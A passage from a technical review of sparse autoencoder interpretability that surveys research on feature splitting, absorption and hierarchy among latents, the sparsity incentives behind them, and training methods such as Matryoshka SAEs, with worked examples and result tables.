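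The case against atomicity depends on how one interprets the unexplained 45%. The meta-SAE shows that many latents share parts with other latents, but not that a latent is nothing more than those parts. The researchers' own check supports uniqueness, because 94% of latents matched across seeds at the same dictionary size. The later TopK results are better evidence against uniqueness. Paulo and Belrose similarly concluded from them that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of what the model uses.

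Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist at all, and recommended trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their benchmarks give some support for this advice. When they used single latents to classify text, for instance by the sentiment of a product review, the best dictionary size varied between datasets. Larger dictionaries generally did worse on another benchmark, which measured whether removing the latents for one category left the other categories intact.

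They also acknowledged studying only two language models and no very large dictionaries. Their largest dictionary, with 98,304 latents, is about a tenth the size of the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, and the meta-SAE used one half that size. If the share of novel latents were the same in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the 34M dictionary would have several million alive latents without a close match at 4M, and the earthquake latents would be typical.

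## Whether split latents form trees

Some latents in a larger dictionary have a broader counterpart in a smaller one. These latents form a tree only if each narrow latent descends from one broad latent. Bricken and colleagues' graph of mathematics and physics latents was not a tree, and Leask and colleagues found latents that matched several in a smaller dictionary. But both results came from similarity thresholds, and neither study tested directly for nesting.

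### What a nested split requires

A split is nested if it meets these conditions:

- *Containment:* each narrow latent fires only where the broad latent fires.
- *Coverage:* wherever the broad latent fires, at least one of the narrow latents does too.
- *A single parent:* no narrow latent also fits inside another broad latent, unless one of the two broad latents contains the other (as "animal" contains "bird").

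In the made-up example below, a 1 means the latent fires. "Bird" and "polar wildlife" belong to a small dictionary, and the other latents belong to a larger one.

| Input | Bird | Polar wildlife | Songbird | Penguin | Flying animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gull | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Penguin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ostrich | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polar bear | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
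| Bat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The songbird latent is contained in "bird", but the flying-animal latent is not, because it fires on the bat. The larger dictionary's latents do not fully cover "bird", since none of them fire on the ostrich. The penguin latent has two parents, because it fires only where "bird" and "polar wildlife" both fire.

Real latents rarely meet such conditions exactly, because they often activate weakly on inputs outside their main subject. Researchers usually measure how often the parent fires when the child does, and accept a link if that rate exceeds some threshold. In the table, "bird" fires on two of the three inputs that activate "flying animal".

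The larger dictionary may have dropped its broad bird latent, kept it intact, or kept a version that no longer fires on penguins, which would be absorption. In all three cases, the penguin latent still fires only where the small dictionary's bird latent fires. But if absorption has occurred, the penguin latent never fires together with the larger dictionary's own bird latent. A test within one dictionary can therefore miss child latents that have taken over their parent's cases. Comparing two sizes does not show whether a parent has disappeared permanently, since a parent that is missing at one size could return at a larger one.

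### Families of latents in scientific abstracts

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for feature families within single dictionaries. They trained separate TopK SAEs on embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts. Each embedding is one vector that represents a whole abstract, so the latents fire on abstracts rather than tokens. Two latents fire together when one paper involves both subjects.

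The researchers defined a family as a frequent parent latent with several rarer children, and found families as follows:

1. Keep only the latents that a language model can describe well enough to predict which abstracts activate them.
2. For each pair of latents, count the abstracts on which both fire, and divide by the number on which one of them fires.
3. Discard pairs that score below 0.1.
4. Build a maximum spanning tree, which joins the latents by the strongest links available without forming a loop.
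5. Point each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. A latent with no incoming link is the root of a family, which contains everything reachable from it.
6. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in all, then drop families that largely duplicate others.

Suppose a broad latent fires on 1,000 abstracts, a narrow one on 100, and both on 60 of the same abstracts. The score is 0.6 if we divide by the narrow latent's count and 0.06 if we divide by the broad one's. A threshold of 0.1 is much weaker than containment, because even when we divide by the narrow latent's count, a child can fire without its parent on almost 90% of its abstracts.

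The algorithm also removes much of the evidence against a tree. A grid of words and contexts, like the one in the one-layer dictionaries, contains loops. A latent for "the" links to "the" in physics, which links to physics, which links to "of" in physics, and the chain continues through "of" and mathematics back to "the". The algorithm would break this loop by dropping its weakest link. The shape of a family is therefore poor evidence that its latents nest.

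How often siblings fire together is more informative. If the children divide up their parent's cases, each should fire with the parent far more often than with its siblings. The table gives the ratio of these two rates and an F1 score for how well one description of the whole family predicted which abstracts would activate it. F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases found), and a perfect classifier scores 1. The sizes and scores are medians, and a "clean" family is one whose description predicted its firing well.

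| Field | Dictionary size | Active latents | Family size | Parent–child to child–child ratio | F1 | Latents in a clean family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 16 | 6 | 11.0 | 0.86 | 36% |
| Astronomy | 6,144 | 32 | 6 | 11.8 | 0.86 | 31% |
| Astronomy | 9,216 | 64 | 7 | 6.9 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 3,072 | 16 | 5 | 2.4 | 0.73 | 23% |
| Machine learning | 6,144 | 32 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.73 | 30% |
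| Machine learning | 9,216 | 64 | 7 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 41% |

The astronomy families look fairly tree-like by this measure, but in the largest machine-learning dictionary, siblings fired together almost as often as they fired with their parent. Part of the drop in this measure at the largest size may come from having 64 latents active on each abstract instead of 16, which makes latents more likely to fire together by chance.

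One family in the largest astronomy dictionary, labelled "Machine Learning", has latents for deep learning, generative adversarial networks, transformers, artificial neural networks, artificial intelligence, automation, Gaussian processes and regression. These subjects are related, but they are not all kinds of machine learning, since artificial intelligence is the broader field. The algorithm makes the more frequent latent the parent, so a narrow subject that astronomers mention often could end up above a broader one that they rarely mention.

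Each latent in this family had a rough counterpart in the machine-learning dictionary, with an average cosine similarity of 0.59. Descriptions of the counterparts predicted when the astronomy latents fired almost as well as the astronomy latents' own descriptions did. Yet some pairs with cosines above 0.95 had little meaning in common, such as "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". O'Neill and colleagues also looked for similar clusters among the decoder directions of a single dictionary but found none.

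### Tracing astronomy latents across three sizes

O'Neill and colleagues tracked latents between dictionaries by matching each latent in a larger dictionary to the latent in a smaller one with the closest decoder direction. Some latents recurred, such as one for O-type stars that appeared once in each of the three astronomy dictionaries, with cosine similarities above 0.98. Among the dictionaries with 16 active latents, more than 1,100 latents in the smallest had matches above 0.95 in both larger ones.

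Other latents remained in the larger dictionaries alongside new, narrower ones. All three dictionaries had a general latent for periodicity, and the larger ones added more specific latents, including one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (a type of active galaxy) that appeared only at the largest size. The researchers did not check whether the general latent still fired on all the cases it had covered in the smaller dictionaries.

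The largest dictionary also had novel latents whose matches were meaningless. The latents for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models of the universe and for Lyman-break galaxies were both closest to a latent for luminous blue variables, a type of star. The researchers suggested that the similar acronyms (LTB, LBG and LBV) might explain the match. The method would therefore assign a parent to these two novel latents even though they have none.

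The same matches can be used to test whether descent is consistent. In a clean tree, tracing latents from the largest dictionary directly to the smallest should give the same ancestors as tracing them through the middle one. The researchers compared the groups of descendants that the two routes produced. Some groups were identical, but nearly all of these had three latents or fewer. For the rest, the overlap usually ranged from zero to 60%. This is evidence against a clean tree of decoder directions, but the number of active latents changed along with dictionary size, so size may not be the only cause.

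### Hierarchies that allow several parents

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested for hierarchy without assuming a tree. They drew up requirements from research on taxonomies and SAEs, including that:

- a parent should be more general than its children
- siblings should be similar in meaning
- a parent should fire whenever its child does, and usually at least as strongly
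- when a parent fires, at least one of its children often should too
- the firing strengths of parents and children should rise and fall together.

They trained SAEs on image representations from several models, including CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They used 500,000 images to link latents according to how often one fired when the other did, and another 500,000 to evaluate the links. A latent could have any number of parents.

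For CLIP, the hierarchy in a standard TopK dictionary included about a third of the latents, or 2,120 on average, joined by 3,011 links. A set of trees has fewer links than members, so at least 890 of these links gave a latent an additional parent. Most of the hierarchy had only two levels.

Parents in this dictionary were usually more general than their children, and siblings were similar. However, when a parent fired, its children often did not, so coverage was poor. This is not always a fault, because a parent latent for birds may fire on a type of bird for which the dictionary has no latent. The results are less informative about containment, since the researchers included only pairs in which the parent fired on most of the child's images.

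A parent latent can also link images that look quite different but share a word. In a dictionary trained with a modified method, Grandien and colleagues found one that covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learns from captions, and the word "pool" connects all three.

Some apparent parents may be spurious. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, searched for parents in a standard dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. They checked whether each relation in a sample held up on new data, whether the child added information beyond its parents, and whether a language model judged the relation sensible. Only 41% passed all the checks. Relations with one parent held up on new data 72% of the time, compared with 33% for those with several. A raw count of latents with several parents could therefore exaggerate how far a dictionary departs from a tree.

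Shen and colleagues also developed a training method that evaluates each possible set of parents as a whole. In the resulting dictionary, 24% of the latents with a parent had more than one, and 97% of the sampled relations with several parents held up on new data. Because the method trains the dictionary to support such relations, the 24% figure may not apply to standard dictionaries.

In one example, a latent for appellants in court cases had three parents, one that fired on appeals courts, one on forms of the word "appeal" and one on parties to a lawsuit. All three parents fired together on 442 of the child's 484 tokens and on only six other tokens, though the child accounted for at most 38% of any one parent's activity. The child is therefore almost exactly the overlap of its parents, as composition would predict. It still improved the reconstruction where all four latents fired, so it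 may carry some information of its own.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a lattice, which suits such cases better than a tree. It treats each latent as the set of inputs on which the latent fires, and arranges these sets and their overlaps so that one set can lie inside several larger ones. In the bird table, the overlap of "bird" and "polar wildlife" contains only the penguin and lies below both in the lattice.

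A clean split may be impossible because a ReLU latent fires only on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. If the activations for other birds surrounded those for penguins, no single latent could fire on all the penguins and none of the other birds. Several latents could still identify the penguins by firing together, as the three parents do for appellants.

The studies used different criteria, but in each of them most latents fell outside the hierarchies. About two-thirds were outside in the standard CLIP dictionary, 65% had neither a parent nor a child in Shen and colleagues' modified dictionary, and 59% to 77% belonged to no clean family in the dictionaries for abstracts. Some of these latents probably did come from splits, because a child whose parent has disappeared or stopped activating can look unrelated to anything else in its dictionary.

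### The "starts with S" latent

Chanin and colleagues used a task with known answers to study whether a parent latent keeps firing on the cases its children cover. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activations on that word. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations. They used the probes as a reference for whether the activations contained the first letter.

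The researchers then searched Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latent that best matched each probe. None of the dictionaries matched the probes' accuracy. In one of the smaller dictionaries, for layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified this word correctly and the model could spell it.

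Another latent, 1085, fired on "short" and its variants. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on the words that activated it, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

To test whether the model used this contribution, the researchers switched off each active latent in turn. Switching off latent 1085, the "short" latent, greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, while no other latent had much effect. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had this effect. The latent had absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

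The letter L split more cleanly. One dictionary had a latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Using both raised the F1 score by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. A researcher could recover the broad category from these two latents, whereas the "starts with S" latent misses some words that start with S, even though it appears to cover them all.

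To measure absorption more widely, Chanin and colleagues first identified the main latents for each letter, allowing more than one if the letter's feature had split cleanly. They then took the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents activated. A word counted as absorbed if one other latent had a direction at least slightly similar to the probe's and a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

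The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the highest average at about 35%. At that rate, the main latents would miss at least 35 of every 100 words that the probe gets right. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where several latents share the work or the main latent still fires weakly. It also can't be used after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the researchers set the measure's thresholds by hand and did not estimate how often it wrongly reports absorption.

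A parent latent can also weaken without turning off. In the image dictionaries, Grandien and colleagues found that when parent and child both fired, the parent's activation tended to be lower when the child's was higher. They call this soft absorption. Checking only whether the parent fires would miss it.

### Using one latent as a detector

These blind spots are a problem for anyone who uses a single latent to detect a subject. A latent's strongest examples show only where it fires, so they can look convincing even when it misses many cases. In the first-letter task, latents from sparser dictionaries tended to have high precision but low recall. When such a latent fires, the subject is probably present, but its failure to fire is weak evidence that the subject is absent.

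The gaps in a general latent's coverage fall on cases that have their own latent. If the smallpox latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had absorbed the general meaning of biological weapons, a monitor that relied on the general latents could miss texts about smallpox. Nobody has shown that this happens in that dictionary. Finding out would require labelled texts on specific pathogens, not just the latents' top examples. With enough labelled examples, a linear probe may be a better detector than a latent.

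Blind spots also affect attempts to control a model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for a word's first letter and switching on the latent for a different letter. The edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others, and it worked better with smaller dictionaries than with larger ones. Absorption would explain this, because switching off the main latent leaves the letter information in any latent that has absorbed it.

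### Supernodes in attribution graphs

Researchers can also work with whole families without deciding whether they form trees. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of a language model with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses sparse latents to imitate the model's computations instead of reconstructing its activations. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active latents influence one another and the model's answer.

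Such graphs are hard to read because so many latents are active. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers therefore grouped latents with similar roles into *supernodes*. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku can name the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas. The graph for this prompt contains several Texas-related latents, which the researchers merged by hand into one supernode between Dallas and Austin.

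The latents in a supernode only need to play a similar part in answering a particular prompt. They do not have to meet any of the conditions for a nested split, so they can overlap, have different parents or point in different directions. This makes supernodes less vulnerable to absorption. If a general Texas latent does not activate because a narrower one has taken over its role, the researcher can include the narrower one. However, a supernode describes only one prompt, and the same latents might need a different grouping for another. The choice of members also depends on the researcher's judgement.

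Grouping latents by hand is slow. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced researcher. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* instead groups latents by fixed rules, according to how they respond to a small set of test prompts. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* gives a language model descriptions of the latents and lets it form the groups, called supernodes. These supernodes were as interpretable as those made by people. On questions about capitals that required an intermediate step, one of the supernodes matched that step in 97 of 100 prompts, though this test is fairly easy because the step was known in advance.

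## Why a sparsity objective splits features

An SAE's loss depends only on the reconstruction error and how much the latents fire, so training does not directly reward a latent for matching one of the language model's features. Derivations and small simulations in which the true features are known show that this loss often favours dictionaries that compose, split or absorb those features.

### The penalty for a blue square

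Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine latents, one for each colour-shape pair, needs only one.

To compare the L1 penalties, suppose that "blue" and "square" are both present with strength 1, and that their directions **b** and **s** have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation is **b** + **s**. In the dictionary of six, two latents fire with strength 1, for a total of 2. In the dictionary of nine, the "blue square" latent has a decoder direction of length 1 halfway between **b** and **s**, and it must fire with strength √2:

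$$\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{s} = \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{s}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Replacing separate latents for blue and square with one latent for the combination lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41, with zero error in both cases. The penalty falls because the diagonal of a square is shorter than two of its sides together. The reduction is smaller if the two directions are already similar (from 2 to 1.73 at a cosine of 0.5) and larger if more properties combine (from 3 to 1.73 for three at right angles). A ReLU encoder can produce the combined latent because its threshold can be high enough that neither blue nor square alone activates it.

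Demian Till made this argument in February 2024 in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, using two common features and a rare one. If the dictionary has only three latents, the third can represent either the rare feature or the combination of the common ones. By the figures above, a latent for the combination lowers the loss by 0.59λ each time the two common features occur together, where λ is the weight of the penalty. A latent for the rare feature lowers the loss by about 1 − λ each time that feature occurs, because it removes an error of 1 and adds a penalty of λ. With λ at 0.1, the latent for the combination lowers the total loss more if the combination is more than about 15 times as common as the rare feature.

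Till also pointed out that two features may occur together in varying proportions. A single direction cannot reconstruct all the mixtures exactly, so a larger dictionary could have several latents for the same pair, each for a different proportion.

Anders, Neo and colleagues tested the argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), using data inspired by Olah's coloured shapes. There were two sets of two features, and each input combined one feature from each set, as if every object were red or green and round or square. A small network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, with the two features of each set in opposite directions, and the researchers trained SAEs on the result. In one setting, only one of five SAEs learned any of the true features, and the other four learned combinations of features instead. Changing the learning rate or the penalty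 weight did not reliably help.

The SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly when the two strengths varied independently, which the researchers found strange. The L1 penalty is still lower for the pairs in that case, though by less. If both strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the penalty averages 0.94 for the pairs and 1 for the separate features. This explains why the pairs persist, but not why the SAEs learned them more cleanly.

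The example is unusually favourable to composition because two sets of two features form only four pairs, so a dictionary of pairs needs no more latents than a dictionary of individual features. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 20 latents if represented separately, but 100 if represented as pairs. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features when there are many options and each pair is rare.

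### How a child takes over its parent's cases

Absorption needs no additional latents. Chanin and colleagues derive it for a child feature that occurs only with its parent, as "penguin" does with "bird". The parent's direction **p** and the child's direction **c** are at right angles and have length 1. A number δ, from 0 to 1, sets how much of the parent's direction the child's latent has absorbed:

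| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | **p** − δ**c** | **p** |
| Child | **c** | **c** + δ**p** |

When only the parent feature is present, the parent latent fires with strength 1 and the child latent is silent. When both features are present, the parent latent fires with strength 1 − δ and the child latent with strength 1, so the reconstruction is:

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{p} + (\mathbf{c} + \delta\,\mathbf{p}) = \mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$$

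The reconstruction is exact for every value of δ, but total firing falls as δ rises. Suppose the parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 10%. The average total firing is 0.2 + 0.1 × (2 − δ), which falls from 0.4 with no absorption (δ = 0) to 0.3 with full absorption (δ = 1). Average L0 also falls from 0.4 to 0.3, but only when δ reaches 1 and the parent latent stops firing on inputs that contain the child. The L1 penalty falls steadily as δ rises, so training can move towards absorption in small steps.

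In the derivation, the child's decoder vector can grow longer than 1 without increasing the penalty. SAEs usually prevent this by fixing the vector's length or including it in the penalty. With that correction, the penalty falls from 0.4 to about 0.34 instead of 0.3. On inputs with both features, it falls from 2 to 1.41, as it does for the blue square, so a latent that has absorbed its parent is a composition of the parent and child features.

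Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, the first feature's latent absorbed the second feature's direction, while the remaining two latents were unaffected.

Absorption was only partial when the parent feature's strength varied. The child latent contributed a fixed amount of the parent's direction, about 0.78, and the parent latent contributed any remainder. The parent latent fired at 0.22 when the parent feature's strength was 1, at 0.12 when it was 0.9 and not at all when it was 0.75. Milder absorption appeared even when the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time. This result matters more for language models than the idealized derivation does, because relations between features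 in real text are rarely exact.

Shi and colleagues note that the derivation compares only dictionaries that differ in δ. It proves that absorbing gives a lower loss than not absorbing within this group, but a dictionary outside the group could have an even lower loss.

### Counting bits instead of active latents

The sparsity penalty doesn't account for how many latents a dictionary has. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a criterion that does. They imagine using an SAE to send a language model's activations to someone else, and count the bits needed. The message contains the decoder and, for each activation, a list of the active latents and their strengths. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with enough data almost all of the bits go to the lists. Among dictionaries with the same reconstruction error, Ayonrinde et al. prefer the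 one that needs the fewest bits. They call the resulting dictionaries MDL-SAEs, after the minimum description length principle in statistics.

A rough upper limit on the number of bits for each token is:

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Here *B* is the number of bits for each firing strength and *D* is the dictionary size. A GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits for each strength, needs about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376. A dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would have only one latent active at a time, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits, so the sparsest dictionary is not the most concise. (The paper gives 13,993 bits, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.)

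The same idea gives a rule for when a separate latent for "A and B" is worthwhile. Without one, the dictionary has a latent for A and another for B, and both fire when the two features occur together. With one, it has three latents that never fire together: A alone, B alone, and both. The third latent always lowers L0, by the fraction of inputs on which A and B occur together. The number of bits can go either way. A latent that fires with probability *p* takes *H*(*p*) bits on average to report as on or off:

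$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The table applies this to two features that each occur on 10% of inputs.

| A and B together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The third latent is worth adding once the features occur together about two and a half times as often as chance would predict, and never if they are independent. By this rule, "the" in physics should not have its own latent if "the" is about as common in physics as elsewhere, whereas "Golden Gate" probably should.

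The criterion does not prevent absorption by itself. In the example with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, separate parent and child latents take 1.35 bits, while latents with full absorption take only 1.19. Keeping the parent intact takes fewer bits than absorption only if the code uses the hierarchy and encodes the child only when the parent is active. That takes 1.16 bits, but an ordinary SAE has no such structure.

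Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the criterion on SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, all with about the same error. Latents in the sparsest dictionaries resembled whole digits, and those in the densest resembled small fragments. In the dictionary with the shortest description, they resembled pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is sensible, but the data are simple, and a related measure had not tracked interpretability in Anthropic's one-layer language model. The method also takes a lot of compute, because researchers must train many dictionaries before they can choose among them.

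### Which latents are stable

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must meet, whatever the data, whereas the calculations so far compare particular dictionaries. If small changes to the firing strengths and directions can lower the loss, the dictionary is not optimal and its latents are unstable.

For two latents with firing strengths *a* and *b*, the condition concerns what *b* does while *a* is silent. If *μ* is the average of *b* over all inputs, and *b* is sometimes zero, the cosine between their decoder directions must satisfy:

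$$\min_{a=0}\frac{b-\mu}{\mu} \;\le\; -\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{a=0}\frac{b-\mu}{\mu}$$

The same must hold with the latents swapped. In a larger dictionary, the cosines between one latent and all the others form a list. The negative of this list must lie in the convex hull of the firing patterns seen while that latent is inactive, rescaled in the same way. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all.

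Two independent, rare features easily meet the condition. When one is inactive, the other is sometimes inactive too, which gives −1, and sometimes active, which gives a value above 1. Every possible cosine lies in that range.

A parent and child fail this condition. In the example with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the child is always absent when the parent is, so the only value is (0 − 0.1)/0.1 = −1. The condition then requires a cosine of exactly 1, which means the two latents would need identical directions. "Dog" and "labrador" latents that fire wherever their features occur are therefore never stable together.

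In the absorption derivation, the parent latent fires whenever the child latent does, so training can reduce the parent's activation on those inputs and add the difference to the child's decoder direction. If the child sometimes occurred without the parent, the parent latent would need a negative activation on those inputs to keep the reconstruction exact, which ReLU does not allow.

Absorption restores stability by making the latents mutually exclusive. The parent latent fires on 20% of inputs and the child latent on a different 10%. When the parent latent is inactive, the child's value ranges from −1 to 9, and when the child latent is inactive, the parent's ranges from −1 to 4. The cosine between their decoder directions is 0.71, and its negative, −0.71, lies within both ranges. A clean split, with one latent for each breed and none for dogs in general, works in the same way. Dorrell describes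 absorption as a split in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

Dorrell tested the condition on about 3,700 latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small. None of the roughly 14 million pairs violated it on the kind of text used for training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and they tended to involve latents that had become parent and child on the new text. So not every set of latents would meet the condition.

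The test is still weak, because a single input where the child occurs without its parent can be enough for a pair to pass. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, a child that occurred alone 5% of the time would have passed, yet its latent partly absorbed the parent. Dorrell acknowledges that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and that the derivation ignores the encoder and lets each input take whatever firing strengths minimize the loss.

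The same theory predicts that splitting continues as the dictionary grows, towards a limit like the one Gao and colleagues imagined, where each input activates only one latent. If two latents with different directions fire on an input, a new latent pointing at that input could replace them with a lower L1 penalty, as with the blue square. Inputs in the same direction from the decoder's offset can share a latent, and inputs very close to the offset need none. Replying to a comment on his post, Till doubted that a real SAE could reach this limit, because a latent for one direction would also fire on inputs in nearby directions. Dorrell's result leaves out the encoder, so it does not settle this objection.

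### A random dictionary that beats the correct one

A larger dictionary can have a lower loss even when the data contain no combinations or hierarchy. In an example that Shi and colleagues credit to Makelov and colleagues (2025), the data form two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, one for each of two features. A dictionary of 1,000 latents, constructed at random without using the sampled data, has a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two latents at every tested penalty weight up to about 7.

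The likely reason is that the points within each cloud are spread out. Two latents can represent the clouds' centres, but not where a point lies around its centre. With 1,000 directions available, some combination usually comes closer to the point, and the reduction in error outweighs the penalty for the additional firing. The comparison assumes unlimited data, so the advantage does not come from overfitting a small sample.

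A researcher who found these 1,000 latents might conclude that each cloud had hundreds of subtypes. The example shows that a lower loss is not evidence of finer structure, since the additional latents describe only random variation. However, it compares the losses of two dictionaries and does not show what an SAE would learn from the same data.

Makelov and colleagues also found a suggestive case in GPT-2 small. In sentences where the model must work out which of two people receives something, an important property is which name comes first. This property has only two possible values, but at least ten latents shared it, each firing on a small, mostly separate group of prompts with no obvious meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study that tested whether these latents affect the model's output differently, so some of the divisions could still matter to the model.

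### A boundary for merging

Chanin and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that a child's latent takes over some of its parent's cases. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that the parent's latent replaces those of several children, and the details that distinguish the children disappear. This is closer to the reverse of splitting, and *HiPACE* calculates when it happens.

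Each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a component of its own with length α. Suppose *k* children are present at once and the loss adds λ for each active latent. Separate child latents reconstruct the input exactly at a cost of λ*k*. A single parent latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²*k*. The parent latent is cheaper when λ exceeds:

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

When α is 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five. There is no finite boundary for one child, because a single child latent is as sparse as a parent latent and more accurate. In this model, splitting is therefore better when only one child is present at a time, such as when a passage mentions a single breed of dog.

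The researchers trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data in 16 settings. In 12 of them, the change occurred about where the formula predicted. In the other four, the dictionary kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own components, a mixed arrangement that the formula does not cover.

### What training finds

These derivations show that the incentive exists, but training may not reach the dictionaries with the lowest loss. In one version of the experiment by Anders and colleagues, 75% of inputs had only one feature, and the SAEs still did not reliably learn the true features. If the feature strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the true features would have had a lower average L1 penalty than the pairs (0.63 compared with 0.77), so some of these SAEs probably did not reach the best available solution.

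*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a larger gap between theory and training. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, in settings that ranged from no parent–child pairs to every feature belonging to one. None of the SAEs recovered the full set of features, and none had a latent that merged two features, although theory predicts such merging for nested features. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but most latents were not close to any feature, and the share of latents active was 10 to 28 times what the true features would require.

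Longer training made almost no difference in the setting where Plascencia tested it. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with the usual small random batches, also produced no merges and no full recoveries.

Plascencia's SAEs failed in a different way from the one the derivations predict, so they are weak evidence that absorption is rare. They also faced a much harder problem than the SAEs in Chanin and colleagues' simulation, which had only four features, all at right angles. Plascencia's data had up to eight overlapping features active at a time on average, and the SAEs were trained without the usual measures for reviving dead latents. SAEs for real language models do absorb features, as the "starts with S" latent showed. But researchers cannot infer absorption from the loss alone and need to demonstrate it in each case, as Chanin and colleagues did by switching latents off.

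### When the combination is a feature of the model

The derivations of composition and absorption assume that an activation is just the sum of its features. Under that assumption, a latent for "the" in physics adds nothing to separate latents for "the" and for physics. Bricken and colleagues' argument about sharp predictions is a reason to doubt the assumption, because predicting words such as "Lagrangian" may require something specific to the combination.

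Suppose the model adds a component of length 0.5 for the combination, at right angles to the other two directions. Latents for "the" and physics would then leave a squared error of 0.25. A third latent for the new component would remove the error but raise the L1 penalty to 2.5. One latent for the whole combination would also remove the error, with a penalty of 1.5. Training therefore favors a combined latent both because it needs less total activation and because it captures something that the model represents.

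This would be hard to see from the combined latent's direction, which would have a cosine of 0.94 with the plain sum of the "the" and physics directions. The sum would explain 89% of the latent's squared length, and a researcher could easily dismiss the remaining 11% as noise, even though the sharper prediction would come from that part.

Given the sparsity incentive, we should therefore expect a combined latent whether or not the model has a feature for the combination, so finding one doesn't show which of the two readings of a split is right. A better test is the one described for the Einstein latent, which adds only the unexplained part of the direction to the model's activations.

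## Training dictionaries to keep broad features

If the ordinary loss causes splitting and absorption, changing the loss should reduce them. Several research groups have changed it, mainly to get more useful dictionaries, but their results also test this prediction. If absorption falls while the reconstruction stays about as accurate, then absorption wasn't necessary for reconstructing the activations, and the loss was part of the cause.

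### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a series of dictionaries in which each contains all the latents of the smaller ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for Gemma 2 2B as follows:

1. **Order.** Put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points, in this case 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.
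2. **Encode.** Run the encoder once for the whole dictionary and keep only the strongest latents, using BatchTopK.
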